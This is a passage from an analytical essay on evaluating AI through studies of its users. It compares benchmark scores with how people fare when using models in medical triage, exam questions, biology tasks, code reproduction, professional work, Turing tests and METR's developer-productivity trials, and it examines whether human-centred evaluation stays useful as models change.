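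More seriously, uplift doesn't distinguish helping people from replacing them. If everyone in the invented example copied the AI's answers, the team would score 90 and uplift would rise from 30 to 50. A developer who aimed for the highest uplift could end up with a system that leaves the person nothing to do. Complementarity would be zero in that case, but it can rise just because the AI gets worse. If the AI's solo score fell from 90 to 60 while the team's stayed at 70, complementarity would rise from −20 to +10, although nobody was better off.

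Evaluators would therefore need to publish all three scores, and probably more. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing programmers without AI before and after they work with it, which could show whether they learned anything or only copied.

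## What studies with people found that benchmarks did not show

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three models assessed medical scenarios on their own with how well 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom did when using them. On one measure, the models alone did better by more than 60 percentage points. Other researchers found smaller gaps in similar comparisons on exam questions, biology tasks and the checking of published research, and in a few cases people with a model did better than the model alone.

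### Medical advice at home

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right level of care for each scenario from five options, ranging from self-care at home to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined that the scenario was happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Bean and colleagues assigned them at random to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

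The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
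| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses, while the models alone did so 94.9% of the time on average. People using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of responses, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is roughly the difference between 34.5% and 48%.

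Information went missing both before and after the models gave their advice. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. The share of participants' final answers that named a relevant condition was at least 34 points lower than that.

People often left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Two people described the same headache to GPT-4o in similar terms, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that it had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room.

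People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so people did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may explain part of the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a longer list had a better chance. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more when they worked alone. This problem doesn't affect the results for level of care, because every answer was a single choice. The average gap there was about 12 points, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

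Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with how well people did, so a developer could not have used them to identify which scenarios would cause trouble.

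Simulated users were not much better at predicting the results. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them, far more often than real people did. Its results were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. Its scores for naming relevant conditions were unrelated to those of real people.

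Doctors do much of their diagnostic work while taking the patient's history, a step that exam questions leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted.

Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it differently. The study is also better evidence about this way of using AI than about which model to choose. When the models were tested alone, their scores on the level of care differed by up to 16 points, but none of the three groups using them differed significantly from the control group.

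### Exam questions with a person in between

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark, on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, in a study with people. The main study recruited 650 paid participants in the United States. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the help of either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

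To test the models alone, the researchers submitted each full question with its answer options 50 times and let the model reply in free text. Some participants had to attempt each question before they could chat with the model. The table gives the results for those who could chat with it from the start, with uplift and complementarity calculated from the three scores.

| Subject and model | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Uplift | Complementarity |
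|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 92% | +14 | −7 |
| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70% | +29 | −15 |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28% | 73% | 52% | +24 | −21 |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% | +29 | −13 |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 79% | +6 | +6 |
| Elementary maths, Llama | 81% | 88% | 86% | +5 | −2 |
| High school maths, Llama | 45% | 64% | 62% | +17 | −2 |
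| College maths, Llama | 40% | 41% | 46% | +6 | +5 |
| Physics, Llama | 46% | 62% | 67% | +21 | +5 |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79% | 49% | 72% | −7 | −7 |

GPT-4o helped people a lot in mathematics and physics, but they still did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. In those subjects, people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. People's scores without AI shouldn't depend on which model they were assigned, yet on college maths one group scored 28% and the other 40%.

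The two models' scores were much closer when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points on average when the models worked alone, by 9 when people went straight to the model, and by 5 when people tried the question themselves first. Chang and colleagues point out that a developer might then reasonably prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device.

Chang and colleagues found that most errors arose before the model gave its answer. They looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person got a question wrong although GPT-4o had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. Often the person had asked a related but different question or left out necessary information. Bean and colleagues' participants, by contrast, lost at least as much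 accuracy after the model made its suggestions as before.

The interface contributed to this, because participants could not copy and paste the question. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a problem in mind but hasn't written it out. That is a fair model of a patient, but a student with a worksheet would probably paste the question, so the score the model gets alone may be a better guide for that student.

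The results also depend on what counts as the benchmark score. Many leaderboards required the model to reply with only the letter of an option, which left it no room to work out the answer. Scores in this format differed from those of people using the model by 21 points on average, and were lower in eight of the ten combinations of subject and model. Llama scored 43% on elementary maths this way, while people using it scored 86%. A better automated test, which let the model answer freely, cut the average difference by about half, to 10 points.

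### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people stronger models and much more time. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on tasks from eight benchmarks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. In the AI condition they could combine several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the condition without AI they had the ordinary web.

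Ten of the participants did the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did coding tasks, usually one each. The study was therefore not a simple randomised trial, and the results on the written tests depend on very few people.

Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts with web access but no AI scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

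The best model alone beat novices who had several models to choose from on most of the benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, the model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. On a test of molecular biology, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%.

Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception: novices using AI scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from the web.

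Novices showed no benefit from AI on one long task. They scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it, and the difference was not significant. Both groups were given the research paper the task was based on, so the control group may already have had most of what a model could have supplied.

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Seventy-seven could use leading AI models and the web, and the other 76 could use the web but not AI. The assessors did not know which group had produced each result.

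The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). These rates were below the 40.4% and 18.8% that Hong and colleagues had planned for, and the 27% and 12% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. With so few successes, the trial could show little about this outcome. At the control group's success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

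In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. A modest benefit is most plausible, but the data are also compatible with a small harm or with more than twice the success rate.

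Partial progress gives somewhat more reason to think AI helped. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Benchmarks had suggested that AI would make a bigger difference. A leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues note that experts write such test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

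Zhang and colleagues' large effect and Hong and colleagues' small one are compatible. A novice who gets the right answer from a model has finished the task on a written test, but still has to carry it out by hand in a laboratory. This physical work may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and length.

### When an agent does the work

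In the CORE-Bench study, the AI could carry out the task itself. Nadgir and colleagues chose 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, and five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each by running its code. They made 25 attempts by hand, with web search but no AI, and 25 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running as an agent in Codex. At least one person attempted each paper by each method, and the researchers randomised the assignment. Sessions could last up to three hours.

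Work without AI took 2.11 times as long as work with it. That probably understates the difference, because five of the manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent finished without help once the evaluator had started it. In the other six, human help ranged from a small suggestion to redirecting the work after a major error.

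The agent was also good at getting past obstacles, such as missing files and software that would not install. It fully or partly overcame all but 2 of the 114 it recorded, while people working by hand left 11 of 60 unresolved.

This is the only one of the five studies to use a 2026 model, and its result agrees most closely with the benchmark. The same model and scaffold scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1, so a reader of the leaderboard would have expected the agent to do most of the work. The score could not show how much time this would save.

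Nadgir and colleagues measured speed but did not check whether the reproduced results were correct. The five evaluators had co-written the paper, knew when they were using AI, and may have hoped it would help. The researchers add that someone who reproduces a result by hand learns about the code and data, a benefit that the time saved does not measure.

The agent completed 19 of the sessions alone, so those sessions mainly compared a person with a machine. Only the other six could show what a person contributed to the agent's work.

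### Why the gaps differ

These studies have no common scale. Bean and colleagues' control group could search the web, while people answering alone in ChatBench had to rely on what they knew, so the same model looks more useful in ChatBench. Nadgir and colleagues recorded time. The laboratory trial had no score for a model alone because a chat model can't handle the equipment.

How far people fall behind the models depends on the task. Bean and colleagues' participants fell much further behind when they named conditions than when they chose a level of care, although the people, models and conversations were the same. In ChatBench, GPT-4o outscored the people using it by 7 points on elementary maths and 21 on college maths.

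The evidence about users' skill is weaker. In ChatBench's moral scenarios, people alone scored 79%, Llama alone scored 49%, and people using Llama scored 72%, so they evidently rejected much of its bad advice. This fits Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's suggestion that people who are good at a task know better when to overrule the AI. But none of the five studies gave novices and experts the same model for the same task. Nadgir and colleagues' evaluators all had master's degrees in data science and experience of this kind of work, so their results may not apply to beginners.

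The gap between people's results and the model's own score probably also depends on how much of the work the AI does alone. A patient has to describe the symptoms, understand the advice and act on it, and something can go wrong at each step. An evaluator who starts a coding agent and waits has fewer chances to lose information. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink as agents take over more of the work. The CORE-Bench study fits the explanation but can't confirm it, because its tasks and participants also differed from those in the other studies.

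### Results with newer models

AI models' scores on medical exams have kept rising since Bean and colleagues collected their data. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US licensing exam. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks, but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

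High exam scores do not guarantee good advice, even when no real user is involved. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health on written descriptions of patients. The system recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Researchers found these errors without recruiting patients, so better automated tests could catch some of what exam questions miss.

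Developers can also have the system ask follow-up questions, as in Breda and colleagues' study of Fitbit users. This helps when people leave out symptoms at the start of a conversation, but not when they ignore a correct suggestion.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) also tested a more structured conversation. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States through the Google Health app. They compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether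 the appointment went better.

Another experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), did look at what happened with the doctor. Researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Those patients were less satisfied overall, found communication with their doctors less smooth, and were less inclined to follow medical advice. They did not necessarily receive worse care, since a patient who questions an unnecessary prescription may also leave less satisfied.

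None of these newer studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison between people using a chatbot and people using their usual sources, so they can't show whether a current model would help the public recognise a condition, or whether people would still do better with a search engine.

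## The argument that human-centred evaluation survives a change of model

An evaluation's question, procedure and result could each stay useful when a new kind of model arrives. Bean and colleagues asked whether people who consult an AI system about their symptoms choose the right level of care. They ran a randomised trial with written scenarios and found that people chose about equally well with and without the models.

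That result describes models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. The procedure might need changing for an agent that reads a person's medical records before the conversation starts. But the question of whether people end up with the right care still makes sense, and the durability argument is about that question. A lasting question is of little use without a workable way to answer it, but if the question goes out of date, so do the procedure and the result.

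### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Human-centred evaluators measure people's results, beliefs or wellbeing, which they can define without mentioning a model's design or output format.
2. The same measure therefore applies to any system a person can use.
3. The measure still separates systems after their accuracy without users has reached its ceiling.
4. People's needs and psychology change more slowly than models do.

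In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, a University of Michigan white paper, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating the first two. They argue that because models will keep changing, evaluators should focus on outcomes for users and society instead of on the models. They give policymakers similar advice, so that regulations stay robust as the technology advances.

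Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) state the first premise most exactly in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, arguing that the unit of evaluation must be the user's outcome, not the properties of the AI's output. They base this on a review of 28 cases in education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not lead to real benefits. Ibrahim and colleagues also want evaluators to measure people, but their concern is validity. They point out that a program can label a reply as manipulative, but only a study of the user can establish whether the reply changed a decision.

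The third and fourth premises are inferences that a defender of durability needs, and the evidence for them is weaker.

### Defining the outcome without the model

Jabbour and colleagues give the example of a hospital choosing a model to summarise doctors' conversations with patients. The hospital may care about the time clinicians save, how patients fare and what the system costs to run. All three measures would mean the same thing if an agent replaced the model.

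Mondal and Bhardwaj express the idea as a formula for what they call utility:

U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t)

Here u is the user, G the user's goal, D the setting and t the time of measurement. C is a list of indicators of what the user can do, such as the quality of decisions or how much the user remembers later. The AI system appears only as y, so the definition works for any system.

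Some human-centred measures depend more on the technology. Lee and colleagues, for example, counted people's edits to GPT-3's suggestions, but an agent that delivers a finished report offers no suggestions to edit. The first premise holds better for measures of what people achieve and how AI affects them than for measures of the interaction itself.

A more serious difficulty is that the questions behind benchmarks can last too. "How often does the system identify the cause of a patient's symptoms?" doesn't depend on a model's design either, and it applies to reasoning models as well as chat models. MedQA, one procedure for answering that question, has become saturated. METR's time horizon has likewise kept its meaning from GPT-2 to current agents, although METR has had to replace the tasks. It is therefore unfair to compare the lasting question behind a study of people with the procedure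 used in a benchmark.

Defenders could reply that the question about people is the one a hospital or a patient needs answered. That is a good reason to ask it, but it is again an argument from validity. Durability would favour human-centred evaluation only if questions about people stayed informative for longer than questions about models.

### Agents that work without a user

The second premise covers any system a person can use, but agents increasingly finish jobs with nobody taking part. The usual reply is that someone still sets the task, relies on the result or is affected by it. Ibrahim and colleagues include delegation among their five ways of using AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give an AI coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. They list five groups whose outcomes matter, including users of the finished software, who may never see the assistant.

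Content moderation is a real case of the same kind. Social media companies use AI to screen tens of millions of messages a day, and the people who write those messages never talk to the model. Jabbour and colleagues suggest measuring how often the system wrongly penalises legitimate posts and how much distressing material still reaches users and human moderators.

This reply saves the question, but a study of people may then add little to an automated test. Suppose people hand the whole task to an agent and pass on whatever it produces. Their score with the AI, T, then equals the agent's own score, A, and

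uplift = T − H = A − H

where H is what people score alone. H doesn't depend on the agent, so uplift ranks agents exactly as an automated test on the same tasks would, and it stops separating them at the same point. The CORE-Bench trial came close to this situation, since the agent finished most of the assisted sessions without help.

Researchers could still study whether people delegate the right tasks, notice the agent's mistakes or are harmed by them. These effects are harder to trace to the agent. Someone's experience of a piece of software, for instance, also depends on its designers, its price and the device it runs on.

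Merali's (2025) experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* shows that one measure can apply widely, but also that a procedure can tie it to one kind of product. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. The experiment used the same grading and timing for all 13 models, and both would also work for an agent.

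Participants used every model through a text chat with limited access to tools. AI raised their earnings, including bonuses for good work, by $1.58 per minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the gain was $0.34 per minute and not statistically significant. Merali warns that the text-chat design may understate what current models can do on these multi-step tasks.

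### Whether people's results separate the best models

Merali's experiment is also the most direct test of the third premise, because the same experts graded answers that the models produced alone. The figures below cover the analysis and writing tasks, with uplift and complementarity calculated from the grades.

| | Weakest models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
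| Person with model | About 4.3 | About 4.3 |
| Uplift | About +0.8 | About +0.8 |
| Complementarity | +0.6 to +0.8 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

The models' own answers improved by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in training computation, but the work people did with the models did not improve. Only the test without users separated the models, which is the reverse of what the third premise predicts.

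Merali concludes that people improved the weaker models' drafts but lowered the quality of the strongest models' answers towards their own level. Lack of incentive is unlikely to explain the lower quality. A grade of 5 or more doubled the pay for a task, so many people with the strongest models could have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. However, with only about 40 people per condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest trend.

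The gap between the two models in ChatBench was also smaller when people used them. In Bean and colleagues' trial, none of the three models clearly improved people's choice of care, although the models scored differently when tested alone. This doesn't prove the three models had equal effects.

One likely reason is that people don't make full use of good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, the person and the AI together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one radiology study the paper cites, AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. A more accurate model would help such radiologists less than its accuracy suggests.

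People did work faster with the newer models Merali tested, and each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. But evaluators usually want to compare leading models released only months apart. At that rate, a three-month difference would save about 2% of the time, or at most half a minute on a task that took people about 25 minutes without AI. If individual times vary by about 50% around the average, a trial would need roughly 9,000 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

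People's results can also reach a ceiling. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment on ways of getting people to work better with AI. On one of its two tasks, 68% of the submissions scored 20 out of 20, which left too little variation to detect whether the training had worked. The language model that graded the task was generous, giving an average score of 17.3, while human graders gave an average of 11.8. Better grading would have left more room for scores to vary, as better scoring does for a saturated benchmark.

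There are still reasons to keep the third premise. Merali's participants averaged about 4.3 out of 7, which left plenty of room for a system that people could use better. The obstacle was how people and models worked together. A developer could improve that without making the model more accurate, for example by having it ask more questions, as in Google's study of Fitbit users. A study of people could detect such an improvement, but a benchmark that supplies all the symptoms at the start could not.

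Chang and colleagues provide some support for this from individual questions in ChatBench. A model's accuracy on a question when working alone correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If the underlying accuracies had been the same, random variation would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. People's results therefore contain information that the model's own score does not. These results are probably more useful for comparing products, with their different instructions and interfaces, than for ranking the models inside them.

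Researchers can also look at outcomes other than the quality of the work. The models in ImpactBench differed widely in how well they avoided harmful behaviour, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used simulated users, so we don't yet know whether outcomes for real people would differ as much.

Mondal and Bhardwaj want separate results for each kind of user, goal and setting, because an average can hide large differences. Two systems with the same average might differ greatly for beginners. But each group is smaller than the whole sample, so a study needs more participants to detect the difference.

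### How fast people change

The fourth premise combines needs, which change slowly, with skills, habits and expectations, which may change faster. A man with an infection needs treatment whatever software he consults. But he may learn to describe his symptoms more fully, stop checking the advice, or lose the habit of thinking the problem through first.

In six of Mondal and Bhardwaj's 28 cases, evaluators mistook short-term or assisted performance for lasting ability. One case concerns programmers whose skills declined, and another, students who used an AI assistant in an introductory programming course. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore want researchers to test people without AI after they have used it for some time.

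A loss of skill can make an AI system look better. Suppose people score 40 alone and 70 with AI, so uplift is 30. After a year of relying on the system, they still score 70 with it but only 30 without it. Uplift has risen to 40 only because people have become worse at working alone.

Mondal and Bhardwaj's formula can reveal this because it allows two baselines. The system adds 40 points to what people can do without AI now. Their assisted score is 30 points higher than their score before they ever used the system, but their unassisted score is 10 points lower, a loss that only the comparison with the earlier score shows.

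Jabbour and colleagues note that a system that worked well may get worse at its job even if the model doesn't change, because hospitals revise their practices and people keep inventing new forms of offensive language. They recommend continuing to monitor outcomes such as time saved and patients' health.

New technology also raises new questions about people. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, emotional harm from AI companions was once hypothetical but is now the subject of lawsuits and a US government inquiry. An evaluator who asked only the questions people were asking about plain language models would have missed this harm.

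The fourth premise is therefore partly false as a general claim. A question can stay relevant on a weaker premise, that some human needs remain important while models change. Getting the right medical care is one such need. But people may still change how they respond to AI, so a past result may go out of date even if the model stays the same.

### The Turing test

The longest-running example is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its standard form, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Turing meant the test as a practical replacement for the question "can machines think?"

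The Turing test is human-centred in that its outcome is what a person comes to believe after talking to a machine. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes it as at least as much a measure of human behaviour as of machines. Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025 that language models had passed.

The main experiments involved 284 people and 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The systems included GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and Llama played some games with minimal instructions and others with instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges mistook the machine for the human. A score of 50% means they couldn't tell the two apart.

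| System | Minimal instructions | Instructions to play a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | Not tested |

The same format worked for a program with hand-written rules and for language models released half a century later. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks such as describing pictures and estimating colours, with 72,191 tests on 37 AI systems. This is good evidence for the second premise, since Turing could not have known how any of these systems would work.

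However, the Turing test no longer served its original purpose of distinguishing leading systems from people, even when judges had more time. In 15-minute games, they chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%, but ELIZA only 17%.

The test could still distinguish some systems. In the shorter games, the gap between GPT-4.5 and Llama playing a character was almost four standard errors, if the games were independent. In the longer games, GPT-5 and Llama were less than one standard error apart. The ranking had little to do with general ability, since GPT-4o with minimal instructions did no better than ELIZA. Instructing GPT-4.5 to play a character doubled its score, so the result depended on the researchers' instructions as well as the model.

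People's ideas about machines have also changed what the Turing test measures. Turing expected judges to ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something had become a fairly reliable sign of being human. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Bergen told PsyPost that the test is "increasingly" measuring "humanlikeness" (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Jones and Bergen think results could shift quickly as people's expectations change, which is direct evidence against the strong version of the fourth premise.

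It took 75 years for a machine to pass the Turing test, whereas the best models were close to the ceiling on MMLU after 39 months. But the Turing test lasted mainly because it was hard, and only partly because its format suited any machine that could exchange text. For most of those 75 years, no program could hold a convincing conversation on an open topic. A medical exam from 1950 would have lasted nearly as long, because no program could have answered its questions either.

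Researchers could make the Turing test hard again. Jones and Bergen suggest conversations of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. The students in their study were harder to fool than the paid online participants, possibly because they could ask about slang and life on their own campus. But a test with trained judges would be a different procedure, and a machine that failed it might be just as convincing to ordinary people as the models that passed in 2025.

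## Whether a study with people can be repeated on the next model

A question about people can stay relevant through several generations of AI, but researchers also have to be able to repeat the study when a new model arrives. METR's first trial with software developers gave a clear result in 2025. When it repeated the trial with newer tools, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR no longer trusted the result.

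### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

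When they could use AI, most developers worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. If METR had only asked the developers how much AI helped, it would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

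Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experienced people working on mature projects. They did not conclude that AI slows developers in general, or that later models would slow the same developers. In *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Rush told Fortune developers spent a lot of time cleaning up AI-written code to make it fit the project.

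### The second trial

METR started again in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. It cut the pay to $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
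| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the results suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, although both later intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

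More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR attributes most of this to rising expectations of AI, but the pay cut probably contributed.

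The time a task took had become hard to measure, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, leaves it running for 50 minutes, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task has taken 75 minutes by the clock but 25 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, using AI took 25% longer by the clock but 58% less of the developer's attention.

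In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to gauge how much the missing tasks mattered. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole second trial, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped those most, TFD got a speed-up of about 20%. This figure is a rough illustration because nobody has data on the missing tasks, and it deliberately leans towards a large effect.

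### Why the comparison group stops working

The trouble METR had will affect any trial that asks people to give up a tool they have come to rely on. If w is the share of work that people withhold from a trial, the average saving across all their work is

average saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted work + w × saving on withheld work

Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on work people submit to a trial and 50% on work they withhold. If they withhold 40% of their work, the average saving is 23%, but the trial measures only the 5% saving on submitted work. A year later, with a better model, people withhold 70%. The average saving is now 36.5%, but repeating the trial would still give 5% and miss the improvement.

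A trial like this also gets more expensive as AI improves. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without, researchers must pay for 18 extra hours whenever it is randomly assigned to the comparison group. At METR's lower rate, those hours cost $900.

It is also hard to keep AI out of a comparison group. METR let developers use search engines in the condition without AI, although some search engines use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorised use of AI among the threats to such trials and recommends monitoring what participants actually use. It also cites interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials and who reported that people's starting abilities kept changing.

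Researchers can avoid banning AI by letting the comparison group use its usual sources, as Bean and colleagues did. In 2024 that mostly meant searching the web, but in a repeat many people would probably choose a chatbot. The trial would then compare the assigned system with the AI people already use, which is useful but different from comparing AI with no AI. The measured difference could be close to zero even if AI had greatly improved people's decisions.

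### Comparing an old model with a new one

If nobody will work without AI, researchers can give one group the older model and the other the newer one. METR had listed fixed-task experiments among its possible replacements for the developer trial, and in November 2026 it combined that design with a comparison of two models. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

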